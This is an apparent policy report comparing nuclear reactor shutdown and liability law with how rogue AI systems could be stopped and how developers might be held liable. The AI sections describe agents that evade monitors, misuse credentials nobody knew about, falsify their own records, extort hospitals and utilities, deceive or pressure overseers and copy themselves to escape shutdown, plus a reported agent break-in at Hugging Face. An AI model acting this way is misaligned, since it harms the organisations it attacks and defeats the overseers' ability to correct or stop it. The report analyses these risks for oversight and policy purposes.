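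Anyone can petition the NRC to close a nuclear plant, but the agency seldom agrees, and American judges usually refuse to second-guess its decision not to act. An operator that is ordered to shut down can ask the courts to review the order. For AI, by contrast, no agency has the NRC's powers, so a court may be the only body able to compel an unwilling developer to shut down a system. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) find in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that American officials could not quickly and lawfully cut off an AI system's electricity, and that if companies refused to act, the realistic way to force a shutdown would be through the courts.

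## Can an AI system be stopped the way a reactor can?

Plant staff can end a reactor's chain reaction within seconds, although the fuel stays dangerous for much longer. An AI developer can switch off a model about as fast if every copy is running on the developer's own computers. If copies are running elsewhere, no single company or official can be sure of stopping them all, even with the legal authority to do so.

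### Control rods and leftover heat

Sensors in a nuclear plant track pressure, temperature and the number of neutrons in the core. If a reading passes a set limit, the control rods go in automatically. In pressurised water reactors, the most common type, electromagnets hold the rods above the core. When the current stops, the rods fall in, so a power failure also shuts the reactor down. In boiling water reactors like those at Fukushima, stored pressure drives the rods in from below. In both designs, the chain reaction dies away within seconds.

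The rods have no effect on the heat from radioactive products in the fuel. This decay heat is about 6.5 per cent of full power at the moment of shutdown, 1.5 per cent after an hour and 0.4 per cent after a day. A US Energy Department handbook, reproduced in Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, gives rounder figures of 7, 2 and 1 per cent. A large reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, so after a day it still gives off about 12 megawatts, enough to boil away roughly 400 tonnes of cold water a day.

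The shutdown at Fukushima worked. TEPCO's *Accident Review* records that all the control rods in the three running reactors went in automatically after the earthquake, and that emergency cooling started. Then the tsunami knocked out the power. Staff tried to pump water in with fire engines, but the pumps could not overcome the pressure inside the reactors, and the staff took too long to lower it. Simulations suggest that the fuel in Unit 1 was already failing four or five hours after the wave.

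The IAEA Director General's 2015 report on the Fukushima Daiichi accident lists three things a plant must always do: control the chain reaction, remove heat from the fuel, and confine radioactive material. The Fukushima plant did only the first. Engineers therefore don't treat a reactor as safe until it reaches cold shutdown, which TEPCO's *Understanding the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* defines as a stable state with the water below 100°C. The Japanese government announced that the damaged reactors had reached a comparable condition only in December 2011, nine months after the control rods were inserted.

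### Six ways to stop an AI system

A powerful AI system runs across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull" (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026). A white paper by Colgan and colleagues for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab arranges the possible responses in six levels, with cutting the power last because it is the least precise and costs the most.

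| Response | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the system | Developer or deployer | The system conceals what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it and cancel its credentials | Developer and cloud provider | It has credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3. Stop the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer does not control |
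| 4. Close the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, does not respond or has lost control of its own systems; a court order takes time |
| 5. Cut the data centre's network connections | Internet carriers, exchanges and the owner of the building | Officials must reach many private companies, one missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
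| 6. Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator and government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system is using computers abroad |

OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face. An AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to anything that looks dangerous. Axios reports that staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Reactor designers also favor stopping when in doubt, but a reactor's equipment shuts it down in seconds. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

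A monitor can miss many attacks. Anthropic tested one on 40 simulated attacks, running each attack ten times. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time.

Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let a program into other systems. Cancelling them can make an agent harmless even while the model is still running. Salesforce sells a product that can cancel them for a single agent or a company's whole account. But people can cancel only the credentials they know about, and Colgan and colleagues report that AI agents have acquired and used credentials their operators did not know existed.

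Officials would need to cut the power only if every less drastic measure had failed. The paper gives four ways this could happen. The developer might be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons, or unable to. The AI system might have used the company's own credentials and monitoring against it. Or the people responsible might not agree quickly enough that the system was out of control. These failures would rarely coincide by chance, but a capable system could cause them all at once by deceiving or pressuring the people in charge.

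### An agent in a rented data centre

Colgan and colleagues chose an example well short of a national catastrophe, because in a catastrophe officials might disregard legal obstacles. In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model and fine-tunes it, or trains it further, for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent in a colocation centre, a building where many companies rent space or computers.

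Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It extracts payments from them, describing these as consulting fees, and creates more credentials for itself under the firm's account. The firm notices nothing because the agent's records are false.

The developer can't stop this agent. Its licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the fine-tuned model or the computers it runs on. The firm could stop the agent if somebody convinced it that its records were wrong. The building's owner could switch off the firm's machines, but might prefer to wait for a court order rather than cut off a paying customer on the word of outsiders. If a utility cut the power to the building, the other tenants would lose power too.

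Developers more often sell access to a closed model than hand over its weights, and when they sell access they can cut a customer off themselves. The example is therefore mainly a warning about contracts that hand over the weights. It also shows that an AI system can have something like decay heat, because stopping the agent would not close the accounts it had opened or repair the systems it had changed. Each of the few hundred organisations would have to check its own accounts and systems.

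### Cutting the power

American officials lack a quick legal way to cut power to a rogue AI because grid laws do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site in an emergency, as Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains. Lawmakers also did not foresee that something happening inside a building could threaten people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order a disconnection, but the AI might have copied itself elsewhere by then.

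The Energy Department has emergency powers over electricity, but it has mostly used them to keep power plants running. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the Trump administration used powers meant for wars and sudden emergencies to stop utilities from closing old coal plants.

During the heat of summer 2026, the department also let grid operators make data centres switch from the grid to their own generators. It did so six times from May for PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states (Spotlight PA, 2026). An order in October gave a power distributor similar authority (Combs, 2026, in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). These orders show that officials can get data centres off the grid quickly when electricity is short. But their computers keep running, and a court would have to decide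 whether the same powers covered a rogue AI system.

Backup power is the other obstacle. The white paper points to two recent events in which data centres kept running after losing their grid connection. PJM lists three large transfers to backup power in Virginia since 2024. On 10 July 2024, about 60 data centres using roughly 1,500 megawatts left the grid after a series of faults on a power line. They had switched to backup systems, according to the *Incident Review* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. Data Center Dynamics reports that they stayed off the grid for hours. A transfer of similar size followed in February 2025.

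The largest came on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took a power line in northern Virginia out of service. Data centres using about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4 per cent of the electricity PJM was supplying, switched to their own power without warning. Voltage and frequency jumped, and operators took nine minutes to rebalance supply and demand.

In all three cases the data centres' own equipment made the switch, and nobody was trying to shut them down. A utility that deliberately cut their power would probably have got the same result. The generators could then run until their fuel ran out, and trucks could bring more. An effective order would have to cover the generators and batteries as well as the grid connection, and somebody at the site would have to carry it out. Backup generators can keep a dangerous AI system running, whereas at Fukushima working generators would have kept the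 reactors safe after they had stopped.

Some new data centres will hardly need the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects that plan to generate most of their electricity on site, with an announced capacity of about 10,600 megawatts. Officials could try to cut off their gas supply instead of their grid power, but that would involve a different company and probably require another legal power.

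### How an AI system differs from a reactor

A reactor stays in one place, and its regulator knows where it is. Frontier developers also train their models in large data centres that are easy to find. But running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the places that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect. Colgan and colleagues list an AI agent's physical location among the main problems for a shutdown order.

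Unlike a running reactor, an AI model can be copied quickly. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer in about 13 minutes. A copy does nothing until someone runs it on suitable computers, so investigators can still look for those. However, Colgan and colleagues accept that shutting down an agent is unlikely to work if it can re-establish itself faster than people can find it and issue an order. Time also helps a reactor's operator, because the fuel gives off less heat every hour after shutdown, but an unused copy of a model does not become less capable.

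An AI agent may be pursuing a goal that it cannot reach if people switch it off. A reactor has no goals, although it can still respond badly to a shutdown, as Chernobyl's did when its control rods briefly sped up the reaction. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, studied 180,000 transcripts of people using AI systems and found 698 cases in which a system went against its user's intentions or acted deceptively or covertly, according to Fortune (2026). That is about one case per 260 transcripts, and the count includes behaviour much milder than resisting a shutdown. It is still a reason to keep the means of stopping an AI system out of its reach.

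Stopping an AI system can also harm the people who rely on it. In June 2026 the US Justice Department asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power Colossus 2, a data centre owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. The department argued that shutting down the power source would threaten AI innovation and national security, Scientific American reports. According to *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (DiGangi, 2026), the Defense Department disclosed that the military had used Grok, SpaceX's AI model, to fire thousands of missiles in the war with Iran. A government that depends on a model this heavily may be slow to switch it off. Grid operators, by contrast, plan for the sudden loss of a large reactor.

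### Published weights and foreign data centres

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot take them back. A government could order websites to remove the file and cloud companies to stop running it, which would make the model harder to get and might stop most commercial use. But this would not erase copies on private computers, and nobody would have a full list of them. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to be able to shut its system down, but the developer of a published model could shut down only the copies it runs itself.

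Once a developer openly releases a model, no one can control every copy. A regulator would therefore have to act before a dangerous release, as the NRC does when it reviews a reactor before it starts. Most models will never need an emergency shutdown, so this doesn't justify forbidding every open release. But tests before an open release have to answer more questions than tests of a model the developer can still withdraw.

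The US government may be unable to shut down a model in a foreign data centre, even if the model is easy to find. An American order binds American companies, including some that run data centres abroad, but not a foreign company using its own computers. The US would have to persuade the other government to act, and that government could refuse if it doubted the evidence or found the model useful.

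Nuclear law is not much stronger across borders. After Chernobyl, states agreed to warn one another of accidents that could spread radiation abroad, but they gave no one the power to close a reactor in another country. Even warnings can be slow. Early in the Fukushima accident, the IAEA had trouble communicating with its official contact in Japan. But an AI agent, unlike a reactor, might keep running in one country after being stopped in another.

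Changes to the chips themselves might reach further. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid authorisation. The chips would stop when their authorisation lapsed, a little like a reactor whose control rods drop when the magnets holding them up lose power. The think tank says versions of the technology exist but need better protection against tampering, and that the countries with access to these chips would have to coordinate to ensure every advanced chip had it. Older chips without it could still run a copied model.

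### What preparation could change

Colgan and colleagues find that most current proposals address who should decide to stop an AI system but neglect how to carry out that decision. Part of that gap is fairly easy to close. A law could require developers that license out closed weights to be able to stop every licensed copy, which would have given the developer in the paper's example a way to act. It could also require data centre operators to be able to shut down one customer's computers, along with any backup power that feeds them, without shutting down the whole building.

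A hacker or hostile government that gained control of an off switch could disable services that millions of people use. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article against the Kill Switch Act, treats the switch itself as the threat. Requiring two organisations to approve a shutdown would make misuse harder, but would also slow the response to a real emergency.

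Drills would show whether the arrangements work. Fukushima's operators had never practised for losing power and cooling at several reactors at once, and it was not fully clear which Japanese authorities could give binding instructions without delay. The IAEA recommends regular exercises that include severe accidents and simulate using the real equipment. In an AI exercise, a developer, a cloud company and a regulator could try to stop a harmless test agent late on a Sunday night and record how long it took.

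They should also agree beforehand on what would trigger a shutdown. Before Fukushima, Japan's emergency plans called for officials to choose protective measures using a computer model's predictions of radiation doses. The power failure cut off the model's data, so officials had to decide from the condition of the plant instead. The IAEA now advises setting in advance the plant conditions that call for protective measures. For AI, a trigger might be an agent's use of credentials that nobody had issued to it. Responders could then act without settling whether the system was out of control, a dispute that Colgan and colleagues expect to take time.

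A confidential register could record where the most capable models are running and whom to call at each site. It would help with a licensed model in a commercial data centre, but much less with a stolen copy. Hospitals, utilities and government agencies could also keep a backup system or manual procedure ready in case they lose their usual AI supplier. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that interruptions at AI data centres can already endanger vital national functions. Fallbacks would reduce that danger, and officials would find it easier to order a shutdown if they knew patients would still get treatment.

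These measures would not recover published weights, and they would help little if an AI system became dangerous faster than people noticed. The essay *Can't we just unplug it?* describes quicker ways of shutting down servers and data centres as perhaps only "a minor palliative" for rapid gains in capability. It gives more emphasis to anticipating those gains and building cautiously.

If a dangerous system had already spread around the world, governments would be left with much more destructive options. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three: specialised AI tools to fight the system, a shutdown of the global internet, and an electromagnetic pulse from high in the atmosphere to disable electronics. The internet shutdown and the pulse would also disrupt hospitals, banks and power companies, including many that had never used the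 system.

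## Who pays for a nuclear accident?

If a shutdown fails or comes too late, people near the plant may lose their health, homes or income. In the United States, the operator's insurers pay them first. If that money runs out, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the cost of roughly the next $15 billion in claims. Congress then decides whether to provide more. Most other nuclear countries have smaller funds. Some countries make the operator liable without limit, as Japan did before Fukushima, but the Japanese state still had to finance most of the claims.

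### Why Congress limited liability

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors, but few wanted to bear the risk. In March 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Insurers had no accident record to use and would cover only $60 million. A utility could avoid the risk of bankruptcy by building a coal plant instead. Suppliers such as General Electric had other businesses to protect, and one faulty part could have cost them far more than they earned from reactors.

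Both groups told Congress they would probably stay out of nuclear power unless the law limited their liability. This history appears in a draft report to Congress that NRC chairman Christopher Hanson (2021) approved in a *Response Sheet*. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that September. It required operators to buy the $60 million of insurance, promised another $500 million from the government, and limited everyone's combined liability for one accident to the total, $560 million. That limit was about a twelfth of the property damage in Brookhaven's worst case.

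The government's share later shrank. In 1975 Congress required each large reactor's owner to contribute up to $5 million if an accident at any US plant cost more than the insurance covered. By November 1982 there were 80 such reactors, so their owners could together contribute $400 million. Insurers were offering another $160 million, so the industry could cover the full $560 million liability cap. The government's promise to help pay for accidents at large reactors ended, and the cap began to rise as more reactors were added and Congress increased the contributions.

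Congress originally passed the Price-Anderson Act for ten years and has extended it five times. In 2021 the NRC recommended extending it by only ten more years, mainly because new kinds of reactor were on the way, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). In March 2024 Congress extended it by forty years, from the end of 2025 to 31 December 2065, according to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024). The expiry date matters mostly for new reactors, because existing ones keep their protection for as long as they run.

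### Two accidents, $10 billion and $40 billion

The current figures come from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Each site must have $500 million of private liability insurance, however many reactors it has. Premiums average about $1.5 million a year per site. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, the owner of every large reactor owes an equal share of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. These payments form a pool covering 95 reactors, one of which no longer runs. The pool can raise about $15 billion, which brings the total with the insurance to about $15.5 billion.

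Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of damage to the public. Insurance pays the first $500 million. Reactor owners split the remaining $9.5 billion equally across 95 reactors, paying $100 million for each one they own. The owner of the damaged reactor pays the same amount for it as the owner of a reactor 2,000 miles away, and a company with 20 reactors pays $2 billion.

Reactor owners do not have to pay their full share at once. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives a limit of $24.7 million per reactor per year, so the owners would need about four years. The limit protects them from a sudden bill, but it could make victims wait, since the pool would provide only about $2.3 billion a year.

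If an accident causes $40 billion in damage, the insurance and the pool run out at $15.5 billion, leaving $24.5 billion unfunded. A court could add a 5 per cent surcharge to the owners' contributions, raising about $750 million more. The president would then have to send Congress a compensation plan. The Act commits Congress to consider further relief but does not specify the amount or the source of the money.

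More money would be available if several reactors failed together, because each damaged reactor would trigger its own round of contributions. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the liability limit for an accident like Fukushima, with releases from three reactors at one site, would be $47.8 billion. Every owner in the country could then owe about $500 million for each reactor it owns.

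A $40 billion accident is unlikely but plausible. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), the final version of the NRC's report to Congress, gives operators' estimates of the worst accident at their plants. Estimated economic costs outside the plant ranged from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion.

Raising the contributions would reduce the gap, but some owners might not be able to pay. The draft that Hanson approved tested the finances of selected companies and concluded they could afford $20 million to $50 million a year. Above that, small companies and those with several reactors might start to default. The present annual limit is near the bottom of this range. Congress could still make owners pay for more years.

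Small reactors have much less cover. Those below 100 megawatts do not join the pool and need at most $74 million of private insurance. The government pays for any further damage up to a total of $560 million, the same cap as in 1957. One policy could cover a plant of six 77-megawatt NuScale reactors, even though together they would produce almost half as much electricity as a large reactor.

### What victims have to prove

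Most nuclear countries hold operators strictly liable, so victims do not have to prove how a complicated machine failed, according to *Liability for Nuclear Damage*, a guide from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. Victims still have to prove that the accident caused their loss and how large the loss was.

American law is less simple because liability was a matter for the states in 1957, and many of them required proof of fault. Congress left those laws in place, but in 1966 it required operators to waive most of their defences after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", a severe release of radiation that the NRC has formally recognised as such. The operator could then not avoid paying by showing that it had been careful or that somebody else was to blame. *Senate Report 109-99* describes the waiver as part of an exchange in which operators accept liability and the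 law caps it.

The NRC has never declared an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. It decided in 1980 that Three Mile Island did not qualify, so victims of a similar accident might still have to prove fault under state law.

Strict liability is also less helpful to people who fall ill years later. About 2,000 people sued over illnesses that they blamed on the Three Mile Island accident. In 1996 a federal judge dismissed ten test cases because the plaintiffs lacked evidence that they had received enough radiation to cause their illnesses. After a larger accident, many people who did get cancer from the radiation might also be unable to prove it.

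### Channelling

Under the main international treaties, victims can sue only the operator, even if a careless valve maker caused the accident. This rule, called legal channelling, gives victims one obvious defendant and spares dozens of suppliers from each having to buy insurance against the same accident.

The United States uses economic channelling instead. Victims may sue the valve maker, but the operator's insurance and the industry pool pay any damages the valve maker owes. The American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54* calls this "omnibus" cover because it extends to anyone who may be legally responsible. Companies that run nuclear sites for the Energy Department have similar protection, paid for by the government. Brown (2021), writing for a group of these contractors, argued that without this protection the possible claims would be "simply too great for most contractors to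 be able to risk".

Economic channelling may reassure foreign investors less than a rule that nobody can sue them. Its omnibus cover would probably protect a lender, but it does not prevent a lawsuit against the lender. Japan agreed to put $40 billion into small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama, but the plan had stalled by July 2026, according to *担心被“追责” 日本对美核电投资陷僵局* (郭, 2026), a Xinhua report that relays the Financial Times. The Japanese lenders feared being held responsible for an accident. American officials had assured them only orally that they would not be, and a written assurance could have taken months or years.

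The drawback of channelling is that a careless supplier doesn't have to compensate the victims. India tried to correct this in 2010 with a law that let a nuclear operator recover money from a supplier whose faulty equipment or services had caused an accident. Many Indians remembered the 1984 Bhopal disaster, when a gas leak at a chemical plant owned mostly by an American company killed thousands of people and survivors received little compensation. Foreign reactor makers objected to the new rule, and the American and French projects that India had hoped for did not go ahead. India repealed the rule in December 2025, and an operator can now recover money only if its contract allows this or if somebody caused the damage on purpose.

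An operator can still demand good work in its contracts and stop buying from a bad supplier. Channelling therefore suits an industry in which operators know their equipment well. The World Nuclear Association states this assumption explicitly, arguing that an operator spends years helping to build its plant and then monitors every detail of how it runs. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) includes channelling among the principles that might be relevant to AI.

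### The Paris and Vienna conventions

Radiation can cross borders, so many countries have agreed on common liability rules. The Paris Convention of 1960 mostly covers western Europe, and the Vienna Convention of 1963 mostly covers countries elsewhere. Both make the operator strictly and exclusively liable, require it to hold insurance or other security, and send all claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. Both exempt the operator from liability for damage caused by war.

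The original limits were very low. The Paris Convention set a maximum of 15 million special drawing rights (SDR, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), now worth about $21 million in total. The Vienna Convention set a minimum of $5 million. Members of both conventions have since agreed to higher figures, though some Vienna countries have not adopted the new version.

| System | Whom victims can sue | What the operator owes | Further money |
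|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Anyone responsible, but the operator's cover pays | $500 million from insurance, then up to $158 million per reactor from all owners | Congress decides |
| Paris Convention, as revised | The operator | At least €700 million | €500 million from the state, €300 million from member countries together |
| Vienna Convention, original | The operator | At least $5 million | Up to the state |
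| Vienna Convention, as revised | The operator | At least SDR 300 million (about $420 million), part of which the state may provide | Up to the state |
| Japan | The operator | No limit; security of ¥120 billion | State-backed fund |

The United States belongs to neither convention. It has joined a newer treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, whose members help pay for accidents in one another's countries. The NRC estimates that other members would contribute no more than about $57 million for an accident in the United States. China, which has one of the world's largest reactor fleets, has joined none of these treaties. Its domestic rules make an operator liable for up to 300 million yuan, about $40 million, and the state may provide up to 800 million yuan more.

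Several countries, including Germany, Switzerland, Finland, Japan and Russia, set no limit on what the operator owes. They differ in how much money the operator must have ready. Germany, which closed its last reactors in 2023, required €2.5 billion per plant, only about a tenth of it from ordinary insurance. In Russia the state owns the operator, so unlimited liability mostly means that taxpayers would pay.

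These treaties also help only people whose governments have joined them. After Chernobyl, farmers in western Europe had to destroy contaminated milk and vegetables, but the Soviet Union belonged to neither treaty and paid them nothing. Several European governments compensated their own farmers.

### What Three Mile Island cost

Insurers reached the area around Three Mile Island the day after the accident began and opened an office two days later, on 31 March 1979. They gave families cash for food and lodging without waiting to find out who was at fault, even though no one had ordered a general evacuation. They asked families to return what they did not spend, and some people sent back several thousand dollars in total. According to the American Nuclear Society, the insurers paid about $1.2 million to 3,170 claimants for leaving their homes and $92,000 to 636 people for lost wages.

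In 1981, the insurers of the Three Mile Island plant settled a class action over economic losses from the 1979 accident. They paid $20 million to businesses and residents within 25 miles of the plant and $5 million to set up a public health fund. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, the insurers had spent about $71 million. Victims received about $42 million of this, and most of the rest went on legal and other expenses. All the money came from private insurance, and no American accident has used the industry pool.

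Cleaning up the damaged reactor cost far more, about $973 million, and took 12 years. Price-Anderson does not cover a plant's own cleanup. The owner shared the bill with its property insurers, its customers, other utilities, and the state and federal governments. The NRC has since required separate insurance for cleanup, now at least $1.06 billion per site.

The payments show that insurers can act quickly when each claim is small and the total is well below their limit. They are a poor guide to a large accident, in which courts would have to ration the money. If claims threaten to use more than 15 per cent of the fund, a federal court must approve a plan for prioritizing them. The plan keeps early claimants from using up money that people who fall ill later will need.

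### Unlimited liability at Fukushima

In 1999 workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, north-east of Tokyo, accidentally started a chain reaction while mixing uranium by hand, and two of them died. Insurance covered ¥1 billion of the compensation, and the operator's parent company, part of the Sumitomo group, paid the other ¥13.5 billion. Unlimited liability worked as intended in this case because the parent was rich enough to pay.

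Before the Fukushima accident, the assets of the plant's operator, TEPCO, exceeded its debts by about ¥2.5 trillion, and the law required it to have ¥120 billion ready to compensate victims. By late 2025, people forced to leave their homes had received more than ¥11 trillion (about $70 billion), which was over 90 times the required amount and more than four times what TEPCO had been worth on paper.

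Japanese law excuses the operator from liability after "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character". TEPCO might have used this exception, but the government made clear that it did not think it applied. The government also did not let TEPCO go bankrupt. The company's bondholders had a legal right to be paid before accident victims, and TEPCO still had to supply electricity to Tokyo and manage three wrecked reactors.

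Instead the government set up a fund that gives TEPCO money to compensate victims. The government supplies bonds that the fund can cash when needed, and has raised the limit on this support to at least ¥13.5 trillion. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear companies pay into the fund each year, so electricity customers bear part of the cost. The government also bought a controlling stake in TEPCO in 2012. According to the World Nuclear Association, Japan's Board of Audit found in 2022 that repayment could take up to 42 years, and TEPCO's annual contribution had fallen from ¥70 billion to ¥40 billion.

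TEPCO is liable for all the damage, but the state advanced the money and is waiting to be repaid. The victims did better than they would have under a typical liability cap. They received about forty times the €1.5 billion available under the revised Paris Convention. TEPCO's shareholders lost most of their investment but kept their shares in a company that the state was keeping out of bankruptcy. Some of them sued its former executives, and in 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four of them to pay the company ¥13 trillion. No individual could have paid that much, and a higher court overturned the ruling in 2025.

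The World Nuclear Association argues that government decisions made the Fukushima accident much more expensive than it needed to be. Officials kept people out of areas with fairly low radiation for years, and TEPCO had to compensate them while they were away. Scientists disagree about how much harm such doses do, and the association speaks for an industry that would benefit from looser limits. But it is right that the cost of an accident depends partly on what officials do afterwards. This makes unlimited liability hard to insure, because an insurer has to guess how a future government will react.

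### Does the cap make operators careless?

Opponents of Price-Anderson object that an operator can cause a disaster and leave others with most of the cost. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Understanding Nuclear Subsidies* (2021) points out that the liability cap applies regardless of the accident's cause or the size of the damage. *Inadequate Accident Insurance*, by the anti-nuclear group Clamshell Alliance, says plants "privatize profit but socialize risk".

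The incentive to prevent accidents is weaker than the $15.5 billion cap suggests, because the owner of the damaged reactor pays little of that amount. Suppose a precaution would cut the yearly chance of a $40 billion accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, preventing $2 million of expected damage a year. Insurers pay the first layer of claims and the other owners pay most of the second, so the owner's share is about $158 million. The precaution saves the owner only about $8,000 a year in expected payments to victims.

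The owner would also lose its reactor. If losing the plant and cleaning up would cost it $5 billion, the same precaution saves it another $250,000 a year, less whatever property insurance covers. This gives the owner a stronger reason to be careful, but the saving is still only about an eighth of the benefit to the public. Licences and inspections have to provide the rest of the incentive, along with any pressure from insurers and other owners.

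Defenders reply that removing the cap would not make the owner pay $40 billion. A company worth $5 billion would go bankrupt, and victims would share what was left with its other creditors. Under Price-Anderson, victims could count on $15.5 billion. The Congressional Research Service reports that supporters value this certainty and expect claims to be paid faster than through ordinary lawsuits.

This is a strong argument for the industry pool, but a weaker one for the cap. Congress could keep the pool and still make the operator liable for everything above it. The industry answers that companies would then refuse to build reactors. Japan's experience suggests otherwise, since private utilities there built most of the country's roughly 50 reactors under a law with no cap. But that law also shielded suppliers from liability and promised government help if an operator could not pay. Those protections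 may matter more to investors than a cap.

The dispute reached the courts in the 1970s, when people living near two plants that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas challenged the cap. Judge James McMillan ruled in their favour. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977), he found that the cap allowed property to be destroyed without compensation and irrationally placed the cost of accidents on a few citizens. He also thought it encouraged carelessness.

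The US Supreme Court reversed the ruling in June 1978, in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*. It held that the $560 million cap was a permissible choice because a larger accident was very unlikely and Congress had promised to act if one happened. It rejected the finding about carelessness because the cap did not weaken the licensing process and the utility itself would probably suffer the largest losses. It also considered the Act a "reasonably just substitute" for ordinary lawsuits, because victims gained an assured fund and the waiver of defences in exchange for the chance of an unlimited award, which a bankrupt company might never have paid.

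Three Mile Island melted down nine months later and supported the Court's point about the utility's losses, since the cleanup cost over 20 times what the public received. But at Fukushima, the harm to the public was much greater than the operator's value. The Court decided only that Congress was allowed to set a cap, not that a cap was wise. Its reasoning also depends heavily on strict licensing, so the same cap would be harder to defend in an industry without a regulator like the NRC.

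### How large is the subsidy?

If an accident costs more than the liability cap, somebody other than the industry bears the excess. Economists treat the expected value of that excess as a subsidy to nuclear power, and usually express it per reactor-year.

Three estimates of the subsidy's value differ by a factor of more than 35. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that it was worth about $22 million per reactor-year under the rules Congress had adopted in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998, correcting what they considered an error, and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000, or less than 1 per cent of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

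Estimates of the subsidy differ so much because nobody knows how often very large accidents happen. Suppose that such an accident exceeds the cap by $25 billion. If it happens once in a million reactor-years, the subsidy is worth $25,000 per reactor-year, and if it happens once in 10,000, the subsidy is worth $2.5 million. Counting Chernobyl and Fukushima as two large accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years, and assuming that each costs $200 billion, gives about $18 million. Engineers who trust modern risk assessments would choose a figure near the bottom of this range, and people who put more weight on the historical record would choose one near the top.

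Insurers would charge more than the expected loss, because they must hold reserves and want to be paid for uncertainty. The World Nuclear Association reports that they have suggested selling another $10–15 billion of cover for 0.1 to 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. A large reactor produces about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so its operator would pay $8 million to $16 million annually. That is well above the Congressional Budget Office's figure, even though the estimate comes from the industry's own association and the cover would not include every possible loss.

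Estimates also depend on what would happen without the Act. Bankruptcy would limit what a company could lose anyway, so the cap is worth much less to the operator than the full damages above it, though the public would still go uncompensated for most of those damages. The cap is worth more to a large company with other businesses to lose, which is why General Electric cared about it in 1957.

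## Would operator liability work for AI developers?

After a reactor accident, victims know which company to claim against, and its insurers have money ready. An AI developer could cause far more harm than it could pay for, and victims might struggle to prove that its model was responsible. To address this, Cristian Trout would copy most of nuclear liability law, including its cap on liability. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, rejects the cap and would make developers pay for disasters that nearly happened.

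### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) identified four factors that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules control a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

If a company knows more than the state, it makes sense to let the company choose its own precautions and pay for any harm that results. AI developers know more about their models than any government does. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2024), *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said even the leading developers do not know how to build safe systems. He wants liability to make them look for a way to do so, because most of the experts work for them. The gap in knowledge between company and regulator is smaller for reactors,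 since the NRC's engineers can repeat an applicant's calculations.

Liability changes a company's behaviour only to the extent that the company believes the danger is real. A developer that puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 100,000, when it is really 1 in 1,000, will value a precaution at a hundredth of its true worth. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, expects such mistakes to be common among the leading developers. The companies that most underestimate the risks are likely to move fastest and win, a pattern economists call the winner's curse.

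Victims might also never sue. If software that sorts a hospital's messages misses a patient's report of chest pain, the family may not find out that software handled the message. If a faulty AI agent costs ten million people $20 each, the losses total $200 million, but nobody would hire a lawyer over $20. Class actions help with small losses, but only if someone traces them to the same cause. After a large enough catastrophe, there might be no working courts to hear victims' claims.

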